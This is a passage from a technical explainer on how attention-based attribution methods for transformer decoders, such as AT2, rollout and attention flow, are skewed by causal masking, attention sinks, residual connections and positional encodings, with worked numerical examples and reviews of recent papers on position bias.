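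τᵢ = Σ over layers l and heads h of θₗₕ aᵢ,ₗₕ

Here aᵢ,ₗₕ is the attention from head h in layer l to the text, summed over the text's tokens and averaged over the response. If all the coefficients θ are equal, this is plain averaging. In the invented example below, setting the coefficient to 0 for one head and 1 for the other ranks "key" first.

| | The | key | cabinets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
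| Head B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Plain average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| θ = 0 for A, 1 for B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The coefficients come from experiments on the model itself. For each training example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid a random half or so of the source tokens by masking the attention to them, and recorded the probability p of the original response. If vᵢ is 1 for a token that stays and 0 for one that is hidden, the sum of vᵢτᵢ should predict how likely the response remains. Training therefore minimises

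L(θ) = −corr(Σᵢ vᵢτᵢ, log(p / (1 − p)))

averaged over the examples, where corr is the Pearson correlation across the ablations of one example. The logarithm spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, which suits a linear prediction better.

They trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which takes about 64,000 forward passes per model. After that, a new response needs no ablations. Scoring it took less than half the time of a forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when the attention weights had to be recomputed because fast implementations don't store them. The team's earlier method, ContextCite, instead fits a separate linear model to ablations of each response. At 32 forward passes per response, it would use as many passes on about 2,000 responses as AT2 uses in training.

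The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summarizing and answering questions about a given text, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B on how its final answers depended on its written reasoning. AT2 outperformed plain averaging and gradients on both the top-5 drop in log-probability and the correlation between predicted and actual effects of random ablations. It performed about as well as separate linear models fitted with many ablations. Its advantage over plain averaging was especially clear on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly.

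Coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as ones trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on tokens also worked for sentences. This suggests that some heads are generally informative about what the model uses. Their location varies by model, with the largest coefficients in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers in the other two models.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues then used the scores to shorten contexts. Each question in the HotpotQA dataset requires facts from two passages, and the prompt also includes irrelevant ones. They scored all the passages, kept only the highest-scoring ones and had the model answer again. Over 4,000 questions, this produced better answers than using the full context or selecting passages by plain averaging or by a separate linear model with 32 ablations.

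For this test they trained AT2 on HotpotQA itself, so the test doesn't show how well general coefficients would do. Better answers also show only that the selected passages were useful, not that the model relied on them in its first answer.

AT2 can reduce a position preference by giving little weight to heads that mostly attend to the first token or the nearest ones. But each head has one coefficient for all positions, so if an informative head also favours recent tokens, AT2 can't reduce that preference without also reducing the head's useful contribution. The reported results are averages over whole contexts, so they don't show how much of the preference remains.

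The scores are also less specific to the chosen token than the training objective might suggest. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a model which gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both, whichever word it then produces. They add that a weighted sum can't represent interactions. If two sentences state the same fact, hiding either one may not change the answer while hiding both does, and no pair of fixed scores can predict all three results.

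## How causal masking moves attribution toward the first positions

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout and flow would favour the first tokens of a decoder's input. Multiplying masked attention matrices moves weight toward the start even if no single layer gives those tokens extra weight, and the effect is visible with only four tokens.

### Four tokens with uniform attention

Suppose every position attends equally to every token the mask allows. The example leaves out the residual connection, so the mixing coefficient λ is 1, to isolate the effect of the mask.

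| Row | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After one layer, the last row gives each token 0.25. In the second layer, position 4 again gives each position 0.25, but the states at those positions are now mixtures. Token 1 makes up all of the state at position 1, half of the state at position 2, a third at position 3 and a quarter at position 4. Its score is therefore

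¼ × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼) = 0.521

Token 4 is present only in the state at position 4, so it scores ¼ × ¼ = 0.063. Further layers continue the shift:

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.200 | 0.064 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.957 | 0.039 | 0.003 | 0.0002 |

We can also follow the weight down from position 4 in the top layer. At each layer it either stays where it is or moves to an earlier position. Once it reaches token 1 it stays there, because token 1 attends only to itself. With uniform attention, the weight's average distance from token 1 halves at every layer, from 3 at the start to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. In a 1,000-token prompt and a 28-layer model, the same halving leaves less than 0.001% of the weight outside the first token.

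Whatever the attention weights are, tracing attribution back through one more layer never lowers the total on the first k tokens, for any k. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for adding layers at the top of a model in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. Their proof requires that later queries give no more of their attention to any opening stretch of the text than earlier queries do. In attention averaged over many texts, this condition failed in at most one in a million comparisons for ALiBi models and in 0.42% for RoPE models, by tiny amounts. It can fail clearly on a single prompt, for example when a late query attends strongly to a fact near the beginning.

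Attention really is close to uniform in an untrained model, where random queries and keys give scores near zero. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derives the scores for this case. For a long prompt and L layers without residual connections, the score at a fraction x of the way through the prompt, relative to an equal share, is

(ln 1/x)ᴸ⁻¹ / (L − 1)!

With one layer, every token gets an equal share of the attribution. With two layers, a token 1% of the way into the sequence gets 4.6 times an equal share, and a token 90% of the way in gets 0.11 times an equal share.

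Chowdhury also measured how strongly the final state of an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model responds to each input position. The response rose toward the start of the prompt, almost identically with and without RoPE. It also peaked at the last token because of the residual connections. Before training, then, early tokens do influence the output more than those in the middle, so the tilt in rollout isn't purely an artefact of the method.

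### Counting the routes

Early tokens gain because more routes lead from them to the readout position. A route from source position s to readout position t passes through one position per layer and never moves to an earlier one on its way up. It has to cover t − s positions in L steps, and any step may be zero. The number of ways to divide the distance among the steps is the binomial coefficient of (t − s + L − 1) over (L − 1):

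N(s, t) = (t − s + L − 1)! / ((L − 1)! (t − s)!)

For the four tokens and two layers above, this gives 4, 3, 2 and 1 routes. For 28 layers, *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) reports 28 routes to the readout position from the token just before it and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. The readout token has only one route to itself.

Jin and colleagues then work out what each method would score if every edge had the same weight c. Rollout adds up the products along all routes, and each product is cᴸ, so the score is cᴸN(s, t). For a fixed number of layers, the score grows like the distance to the power L − 1.

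Attention flow grows only linearly, as c(t − s + 1). Only t − s + 1 edges leave the source toward positions that can still reach t, so the flow can't exceed their combined capacity. It reaches that limit because a separate route can go to each of these positions in the first layer, stay there, and move to t in the last layer, and no two of these routes share an edge.

| Distance from the readout position | Routes through 28 layers | Flow, in units of c |
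|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 28 | 2 |
| 10 | 348 million | 11 |
| 100 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 101 |

Weighting all routes equally is a simplification. Each row of a softmax matrix sums to one, so queries that see few tokens give each of them a larger weight. Routes through early positions therefore tend to weigh more. In the two-layer example, the first token gets 40% of the total with equal weights and 52% with normalised rows. In trained models, a preference for nearby tokens works in the opposite direction. The route count explains why attribution tilts toward the first positions, but we can't use it to predict how far it tilts in a particular model.

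For attention flow, the top layer sets a limit on the score that does hold for softmax attention. All flow from a source at position s must enter the readout position t from positions s through t. The score therefore can't exceed the readout position's total top-layer attention to those positions, after averaging with the identity. This total never decreases as the source moves earlier. When the flow reaches the limit, as it did in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model that Jin and colleagues examined, the scores never rise from one position to the next, whatever the text contains.

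As expected, rollout over two such Qwen3 models, with residual connections included, shifted from favouring late tokens to favouring early ones as it covered more layers. Its rank correlation with closeness to the readout position was 0.59 over the first two layers and −0.66 over all 28.

### Over-squashing

Graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph, have a similar problem. A node's state has a fixed size, so as more of the graph feeds into it, information from some nodes gets lost. Researchers call this over-squashing, and *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) extends the analysis to decoders. It shows that the sensitivity of the final state at the last position to the embedding of token i is at most

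C × (sum over all routes from i of the product of their edge weights)

Here C is a constant. Each edge weight is the attention weight divided by a normalisation constant, with 1 added when a position attends to itself. Apart from scaling, this is the same sum as in rollout. The proof treats layer normalisation as a constant and the attention weights as independent of the input.

Rollout gives only an upper limit on each token's influence. A token with many routes to the prediction has more ways to affect it, but those routes may carry little influence or cancel out. Rollout's higher scores for early tokens therefore reflect how much influence those tokens could have, which may differ from how much they do have.

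The same paper tested Gemini 1.5 on strings of ones with a single zero at the start or at the end. The model found the first digit considerably easier to report than the last. By 300 digits, it answered "one" when the last digit was zero. This fits the theory, but position isn't the whole explanation, since performance improved when the prompt hinted that the digit might not be a one, or when ones and zeros alternated.

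*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks* (Lee, 2025) calls the other side of the asymmetry a "runway problem". The last token's information can only stay at its own position, while other positions can pick up and rework the first token's information at every layer. Lee suggested that early tokens should also have a lower effective resistance, a measure from electrical circuits that falls as parallel wires are added. Jin and colleagues proved this for equal weights. Effective resistance therefore doesn't avoid the bias toward early tokens, because it also favors tokens with many parallel routes.

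### Collapse onto the first token

The four-token example suggests that all the weight eventually ends up on the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues prove this for a broad class of attention weights in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. Their model has one attention head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. They make two assumptions:

1. The query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer.
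2. The products of the value matrices over successive layers also stay below a fixed size.

Together these bound the states and the attention scores. A softmax over bounded scores can't produce a weight arbitrarily close to zero, so every weight the mask allows is at least some ε > 0 in every layer.

Now consider a token at position j > 1. For weight to end up there, it must not move to any of the j − 1 earlier positions on the way, since it could never come back. Each layer sends at least (j − 1)ε of it to those positions. The token's score after t + 1 layers is therefore at most

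C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ

where C is a constant below 1. As t grows, this goes to zero for every token except the first, whose score goes to one.

How fast this happens depends on ε. If every allowed weight is at least 0.01, the score of the 11th token is below 6% after 28 layers. If ε is one in a million, which a sharply peaked softmax can easily reach, the bound is still above 99.9% and barely constrains the score. The theorem gives the limit for a network of unlimited depth, not a useful estimate for a trained model with 28 layers.

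Wu and colleagues also consider other masks. If each position can see only a fixed window of recent tokens, the weight still collapses onto the first token, but more slowly. If the first K tokens form a prefix that every position can see in full, including positions inside it, the weight collapses onto the prefix, and each of its tokens keeps a share.

A preference for nearby tokens delays the shift toward the first positions. With an ALiBi-style penalty of slope m, the score at distance d from the readout position is, up to constant factors, the number of routes times e⁻ᵐᵈ. In a model with t layers, the score peaks at a distance of about t / (eᵐ − 1), which is about 42 tokens for 28 layers and a slope of 1/2. This distance grows in proportion to depth, so a deeper model needs a stronger penalty to keep the peak in the same place.

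To see whether this affects what models do, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item among eight and report its label. In the training data, the match was equally likely to be at any of the eight positions. Even so, deeper networks were more biased toward items near the start, with or without positional encodings.

Large trained models don't show the full collapse. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout without residual connections to influence measured by the gradient of the predicted token's probability. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, rollout's weight would have to move an average of 62% of the text's length to match the measured influence. Leaving out the residual connections accounts for much of this gap.

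### Attention sinks

In trained models, the first token often gets a large weight within a single layer, which is called an attention sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the sink in each head as the attention that goes to the begin-of-text marker (BOS), then averages over the heads to get a score for the layer. Collapse, by contrast, is a property of the product of many layers' attention matrices. In the four-token example, the weight collapses although no layer has a sink.

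The two also develop differently with depth. Collapse builds up gradually, whereas *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B was low in the initial layers and then jumped around layer 2, as did the length of the first token's state. Some components of that state become extremely large, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that these "massive activations" appear abruptly in one layer.

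Wu and colleagues and Chowdhury both link sinks to the causal structure, but Chowdhury goes too far in calling it their true origin. In Chowdhury's own model of an untrained network, attention is uniform in every layer, so there is no sink. Sinks also occur in vision transformers (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026), which normally have no causal mask.

The mask may still help determine where sinks form. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which sinks under a sliding window formed on the first token of the whole text, not of each window, and sinks under a prefix mask formed on all the prefix tokens. Collapse favours these same tokens. But every later position can also reach them, directly or through other tokens, which makes them convenient sinks for reasons other than collapse.

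A sink can be tied to a position, a token or both, depending on the model and its training. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved BOS to position 16 and found a sink there, but the first position also kept one. In Llama-2-7B, the sink measure at position 1 fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found a stronger dependence on BOS. When training always placed BOS first, removing it after training removed the sink. Models trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

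Researchers are less sure why models need sinks. As Lee recounts, the researchers who named sinks in 2023 attributed them to the softmax, which leaves a head with spare attention to place. Later work found that sink tokens in decoders, like those in BERT, tend to have short value vectors. Replacing the softmax with a function that can output zero weakens sinks, as does gated attention, which lets a head suppress its own output. Both results support the softmax explanation.

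*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* gives a related reason. Repeated averaging makes the states at different positions increasingly similar, and a head that attends mostly to a sink mixes them less. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the stronger claim that softmax models need sinks, based on tasks that depend on a trigger. These accounts are compatible, since a head that does nothing when it isn't needed also avoids unnecessary mixing.

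These accounts describe what a sink is for, but models may produce one in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components responsible in that model, but each is unnecessary in other models that also have sinks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* argues that sinks that look alike can involve different computations, and *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. We therefore can't assume that attention to the first token never affects the output.

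### Both effects in one rollout map

To combine the two effects, suppose every position after the first in the four-token example gives token 1 a weight of 0.7 and divides the remaining 0.3 evenly among the other tokens it can attend to. The table shows the last row of the result, again without residual connections.

| Attention | Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
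| Uniform | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Uniform | 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| With a sink | 1 | 0.700 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| With a sink | 2 | 0.910 | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

With the sink, the weight outside token 1 is 0.3 after one layer and 0.3² = 0.09 after two. Rollout usually gives the residual connection half the weight, which raises the factor per layer from 0.3 to 0.65. Even so, after 28 such layers, less than 0.001% of the weight is outside token 1. A sink that takes 70% of the attention in each layer therefore gets practically all the weight in the rollout map, even if its value vectors are so short that it contributes almost nothing to the model's output.

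Multiplying the layers tilts attribution toward earlier tokens, and removing the first token from the finished map doesn't correct this. In the two-layer map with a sink, the other three tokens then have 61%, 28% and 11% of the remaining weight, even though the last position attends to them equally in both layers. Without a sink, their shares are 57%, 30% and 13%, so most of this tilt comes from the mask.

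## Why attention also gathers at the final positions

In trained decoders, tokens at both ends of a prompt usually influence the prediction more than tokens in the middle. A plot of influence against position is roughly U-shaped, high at the start (primacy) and the end (recency). Task performance can follow the same pattern, which researchers call "lost in the middle". Chowdhury cites 2023 experiments in which GPT-3.5 and Claude used a document less reliably when it was in the middle of a long context than near either end.

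The causal mask explains the rise at the start. At least five things can contribute to the rise at the end: residual connections, positional encodings, a side effect of the mask, extra attention from a position to itself, and what people tend to put at the end of a prompt.

### Residual connections keep weight where it is

The earlier four-token example with uniform attention had no residual connections. With λ at 0.5, as in rollout, position 4 keeps half of its weight and spreads the other half evenly over all four tokens, so its weight is 0.625 on itself and 0.125 on each of the others. The table shows the last row after several layers, for this λ and for a smaller one.

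| λ | Layers | Sum of λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.670 | 0.186 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.626 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 3.0 | 0.638 | 0.176 | 0.089 | 0.096 |

With λ at 0.5, the last token has the highest score after two layers, and the first token has the highest after three. The scores form a U shape across positions at that point, but by the fifth layer they fall steadily from the first token to the last. Weight that leaves position 4 can't return, so the last token's score after L layers is (1 − λ + λ/4)ᴸ.

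Thirty layers at λ = 0.1 give almost the same profile as six layers at λ = 0.5. The sum of λ over the layers is 3 in both cases, and this sum predicts the profile much better than depth does.

Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that residual connections work in this direction in general. Lowering λ in some layers without raising it in any other never increases the total score of the first k tokens, for any k. The proof assumes the same condition on attention as their result about adding layers.

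They also show when rollout collapses onto the first token in a network of unlimited depth. If every allowed attention weight is at least ε, the score of token j is at most

exp(−(j − 1) ε Σλ)

for every j after the first. If the sum of λ grows without limit, this bound goes to zero and the first token ends up with all the weight. If the sum stays finite, later positions keep some weight on themselves. For example, if λ halves at every layer (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on), the sum never exceeds 1, and the last of the four tokens keeps a score of about 0.42 however many layers follow. A constant λ, even a very small one, still leads to collapse in the end. Residual connections alone therefore don't prevent it, but they can delay it well past the depth of a real model.

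Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, reach a similar view by treating depth as continuous. In their account, training determines which positions gain or lose sensitivity, while the residual path lets sensitivity at the last position persist down through the layers. Herasimchyk and colleagues note that Huan and Yuan simulated only 48 positions with four-dimensional states and did not compare the results with trained language models.

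### The size of the spike at the last token

Chowdhury derives an exact profile for the same setting, uniform attention with a constant λ, at any prompt length. The derivation sorts the paths by r, the number of layers in which information passes through attention instead of the residual connection. For a long prompt and L layers, the score at a fraction x of the way in, relative to an equal share, is

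Σᵣ C(L, r) λʳ (1 − λ)ᴸ⁻ʳ (ln 1/x)ʳ⁻¹ / (r − 1)!

where r runs from 1 to L and C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose the r layers. The case r = 0, in which information never passes through attention, gives an extra (1 − λ)ᴸ to the last token alone.

The sum falls steadily from the start of the prompt to the end, so in this theory the right side of the U is a single spike at the last token, with nothing extra for the tokens just before it. The size of the spike depends heavily on λ. The table applies the formula to 24 layers and 2,048 tokens and gives scores as multiples of an equal share.

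| λ | 1% of the way in | Halfway | Just before the last token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 163 |

With λ at 0.1, the last token receives 8% of the total. With λ at 0.5, it still scores higher than its neighbours, but no higher than a token halfway through the prompt. For any fixed λ, the spike shrinks as layers are added, because (1 − λ)ᴸ goes to zero. Chowdhury's claim that the spike doesn't shrink with depth is therefore true only if λ falls as layers are added.

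In the untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, the measured profile had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory. This is good evidence for the slope but little evidence for the spike, because moving one token from first to last in a ranking of 2,048 would change the correlation by only about 0.003. The spike is visible in the plotted measurements, however, and untrained GPT-2 models have the same U-shape.

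Chowdhury then compared the untrained Qwen2 model with a fully trained one on 200 sequences from a question-answering dataset. Training kept the broad U-shape but spread the peak at the end backward over more tokens and added sharp local peaks. To find out what caused the local peaks, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained model's peaks then fell at the joins, and the untrained model had no such peaks. Each excerpt also had its own smaller U-shape. A rise just before a document boundary can therefore appear far from the end of the prompt.

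### Positional encodings that favour nearby tokens

ALiBi's distance penalty favours recent tokens by construction. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that adding any bias that never favours an earlier key over a later one can shift rollout toward recent tokens but never away from them. In the four-token example without residual connections, a slope of 1/2 changes the last row to 0.10, 0.17, 0.28 and 0.46 after one layer. After two layers, the scores are almost equal, at 0.26, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.21. After three, the first token has the highest score, 0.43, and the last has 0.09. So without residual connections, even a steep penalty only delays the drift toward the start.

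Researchers disagree about whether RoPE has a similar preference. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* finds some decay with distance. For queries and keys with two dimensions, which rotate by an angle θ per position, it bounds the attention weight from above and below by constants times

exp(−c (i − j)² θ²)

with a different constant c in each bound. At 0.001 radians per position and with c = 1, the exponent is only −0.01 at a distance of 100 tokens. ALiBi's gentlest slope, 1/256, gives −0.39 at the same distance. The paper itself calls RoPE's decay significantly smaller than that of an ALiBi-style penalty, and adds that the causal mask counteracts it over several layers. The analysis also concentrates on dimensions that rotate slowly. A faster pair of dimensions can complete a full turn within the text, after which its contribution to the score rises again.

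*LLM Biases* (2026) argues that RoPE in its general form need not favour either end. Each pair of dimensions contributes a term of the form

κ cos(ωd − ψ)

where d is the distance, ω is the rotation speed, and the content of the two tokens sets the size κ and the phase ψ. With ω at 0.1 and ψ at 0, the term is largest at distance 0. With ψ at 1, it is largest at distance 10. RoPE therefore lets a head prefer particular distances, and which ones it prefers depends on what the model has learned.

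Measurements on trained heads fit this explanation better than they fit a general decay. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) examined heads in Pythia-410m that attend mainly to the previous token. Averaged over many texts, their scores peaked at a distance of one and then oscillated with RoPE's periods. Chowdhury's untrained model also supports this explanation. Rotation doesn't change the distribution of random queries and keys, so RoPE creates no positional preference on average before training.

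That leaves open how much of a trained model's recency comes from the positional part of the scores. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) tested this on two RoPE models, Llama and GPT-J, by reducing the positional term in the heads it identified as important for learning from examples in the prompt. The standard deviation of attention across different orders of the examples fell by more than a third in both models, averaged over five datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy fell by about a quarter in Llama and an eighth in GPT-J. The positional term in those heads therefore caused part of the sensitivity to order, but most of it remained. The paper suggests that recency also enters in shallower layers, which the test did not modify.

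### How the mask can favour nearby positions

The causal mask can also raise the scores between nearby positions within a layer. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the mask can do this without learned parameters or dependence between the input tokens.

A simplified calculation (not their proof) shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are independent random vectors with many dimensions and the first layer averages everything each position can see. The state at position i is then the mean of the first i vectors, and the state at an earlier position j is the mean of the first j. The two states share j of their vectors, which makes their cosine similarity about

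√(j / i)

For a query at position 100, the similarity is 0.995 with position 99, 0.5 with position 25 and 0.1 with position 1. If the second layer uses the states directly as queries and keys, it will attend most to the nearest positions, even though the original tokens were unrelated.

This calculation depends on layer normalisation, which gives all the states the same length. Without it, an average over more random vectors is shorter, and the shorter length exactly cancels the greater similarity, so every earlier key gets the same score. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders*, a 2026 paper by the same group as *Behind RoPE*. The 2026 paper proves a recency effect of this type in second-layer attention scores, including with residual connections.

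This result is consistent with Chowdhury's uniform attention in untrained models. The calculation above compares the states directly, but Chowdhury's query and key matrices are random and independent of each other, so two similar states don't produce a high score on average. Training can bring a real model closer to the direct comparison by aligning its queries with its keys.

Kim and colleagues found the preference for nearby pairs in trained models, where the learned parameters strengthened it. They also found that the mask distorts RoPE's scores in modern language models, so that the scores depend on where a pair of tokens is in the text as well as the distance between them.

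*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) explains how absolute-position information can enter the model. Under the causal mask, later queries divide their attention among more tokens, and the first position attends only to itself, so the states come to depend on absolute position. The paper estimates the mask's share by switching the mask off in a trained model and measuring how much absolute-position information remains in each head. It attributes what remains to the states that the residual connections carry. The split is approximate because removing the mask also changes those states.

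This makes it hard to attribute recency bias in a RoPE model to RoPE alone. If an attention matrix averaged over many texts favours nearby tokens, the cause may be the rotations, the causal mask or both.

### A position's attention to itself

A position's own token may also get a higher attention score than the tokens before it. Suppose position 4's scores for all four tokens are equal, except that the score for its own token is higher by 1. Its attention to itself then rises from 0.25 to 0.48. If the same happens in every layer and λ is 0.5, the last token's rollout score after six layers is 0.16 instead of 0.06. This works like a stronger residual connection, since both raise the diagonal of the matrix.

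In the first version of their paper, from February 2026, Herasimchyk and colleagues listed this as a fourth force alongside the mask, the residual connections and the positional encoding. They modelled the content part of the attention scores, averaged over 1,000 prompts, as one constant for a position's own token and another for all earlier tokens. On a scale where 1 means all the scores in a group are equal, BLOOM-176B reached 0.86 for own-token scores and 0.84 for earlier tokens, while Falcon-RW-7B reached only 0.53 and 0.45. So the two constants describe BLOOM-176B well but Falcon-RW-7B only roughly.

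The current version keeps only three forces. For ALiBi models, it sets the content scores to zero, including any extra score for a position's own token, and still matches the measured profiles closely. Extra self-attention is a possible cause of late weight, but it doesn't seem necessary to explain the late weight in those models.

The distinction matters when reading a rollout map because the model computes a position's attention to itself for each prompt, while the identity matrix in standard rollout is the same for every prompt.

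### What people put at the end of a prompt

Prompts often end with the question or the instruction, so late tokens may get high scores because they are important. The last word also limits which words can grammatically follow, as "from" did in "Can you stop the dog from". A good attribution method should give these tokens some weight.

A late token's state can also summarise earlier tokens. In Ferrando and colleagues' test with sentences like "A report about the Impressionists", tracing moved credit from later positions to the subject, which suggests the model was using information about "report" from the states at those later positions.

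Late positions can receive extra attention even when their content doesn't explain it. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) had Llama-3-8B predict a number from examples in the prompt. They drew all the examples at random from the same linear formula, so no example's position should matter more than another's. When they summed the attention from the model's answer tokens, the first and last examples received more than those in the middle. Within each example, the variables near the beginning or the end also received more.

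The order of the examples also affected predictions, at least in another model. When the inputs were normally distributed, reversing the examples changed GPT-4o-mini's mean error by 34% with 10 examples, 26% with 20, and 10% with 500. The two results are consistent, but Liu and colleagues did not show that attention at the ends caused the changes in error.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) separated the effect of position from that of meaning in ordinary text using layer conductance, which measures how much of an input's effect on the prediction passes through a given layer. The distribution of this effect across input positions barely changed when they scrambled the words, so much of the position preference does not depend on the text being meaningful. But the preference for late positions was stronger for function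 words, such as "the" and "of", and the preference for early positions was stronger for content words.

Recency also rose steadily with depth, while primacy was slight and faded. Adding layers in rollout has the opposite effect. The measures differ, since conductance describes each layer's part in the prediction and rollout multiplies the layers together. Rahimi and colleagues also used short contexts, which limit the drift toward the start. Even so, their result is a reason not to read rollout's growing primacy as a description of what the upper layers do.

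### Testing the balance in trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested how well rollout predicts measured influence when λ comes from the model itself. For each layer, they compared the length of the states going in, the length of the attention update, and the length of their sum:

λ = (‖sum‖ + ‖attention‖ − ‖input‖) / (2‖sum‖)

This is a Shapley value for two contributors. If attention comes first, it contributes the full length of its update, and if it comes second, it contributes the length of the sum minus the length of the input. λ is the average of these two contributions, divided by the length of the sum. With an input of length 10 and an update of length 4, λ is 0.29 if they point the same way, 0.22 if they are perpendicular, and 0 if they point in opposite directions. A simple ratio of lengths, 4 / (10 + 4), would give 0.29 in all three cases.

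The measured influence is again the gradient of the predicted token's probability, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The table gives the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that rollout's weight would have to move to match the measured influence, so lower is better.

| Model | Encoding | Layers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | Measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | ALiBi | 36 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
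| MPT-7B | ALiBi | 32 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| BLOOM-176B | ALiBi | 70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RoPE | 28 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | RoPE | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | RoPE | 36 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.09 |

Standard rollout is hardly better here than leaving out the residual connection. Over 28 to 80 layers, a λ of 0.5 per layer adds up to between 14 and 40, which is enough to move nearly all the weight to the start. Across all 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.60 with λ at 0.5 and 0.09 with measured values of λ.

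The first version of the paper covered only ALiBi models and reported rank correlations between rollout and the gradient profile. For BLOOM-176B, the correlation was −0.57 without residual connections and 0.91 with them. For MPT-7B, it rose from −0.43 to 0.88. The negative correlations mean that rollout without residual connections tended to rank positions in the reverse of their gradient order.

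The advantage over standard rollout is sometimes smaller. On Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens, the three ALiBi models of about 7 billion parameters had distances of 0.15 to 0.20 with λ at 0.5, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 with measured values. In a longer text, the weight has more positions to move across, so a λ that is too large does less harm in a model of moderate depth. The gap stayed large for the RoPE models.

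The distance also depends on how λ is defined. With the simple ratio of lengths, the average over the ten models was 0.24 instead of 0.10, and the distance for Qwen2.5-72B was 0.48 instead of 0.12. Both definitions use lengths summed over all tokens in the text, which is a weakness in models with massive activations. If 255 states have length 10 and the first token's state has length 1,000, that one state accounts for over 97% of the sum of squares. The measured λ could then be small because of the first token, even if the other positions mix much more.

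Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues can't attribute the U-shape to the architecture alone, because they take λ from trained models. This is a fair objection about the pattern's origin, but it matters less for attribution, which aims to describe the trained model. The estimate of λ also uses no measurements of influence. The RoPE results are further limited because their rollouts use contributions measured on real text and averaged over many prompts. Setting the content scores to zero would have removed RoPE's signal too. Only the ALiBi rollouts isolate the mask, the slopes and the residual connections.

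The researchers also predicted that weakening attention would move influence toward the end and that strengthening it would move influence toward the start. They then tested this by multiplying every attention update by 0.8 or 1.2. All 24 estimated changes, across six models, went in the predicted direction, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the shifts were smaller than predicted. In Qwen2.5-7B, weaker attention raised the last 26 positions' share of influence by 2.2 percentage points, against a prediction of 5.3. In SmolLM3, the share rose by 0.9 points instead of the predicted 9.6. These experiments directly support residual connections as a cause of late influence, but they also suggest that rollout exaggerates the size of this effect.

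### Whether the late weight is real influence

On average, at least some of the attention at the final positions reflects those tokens' influence on the prediction. The gradient profiles rise at both the start and the end, even at 2,048 tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues got similar profiles when they set one embedding at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted token's logit. The two sets of measurements differed by an average of only 0.06 on the same distance scale.

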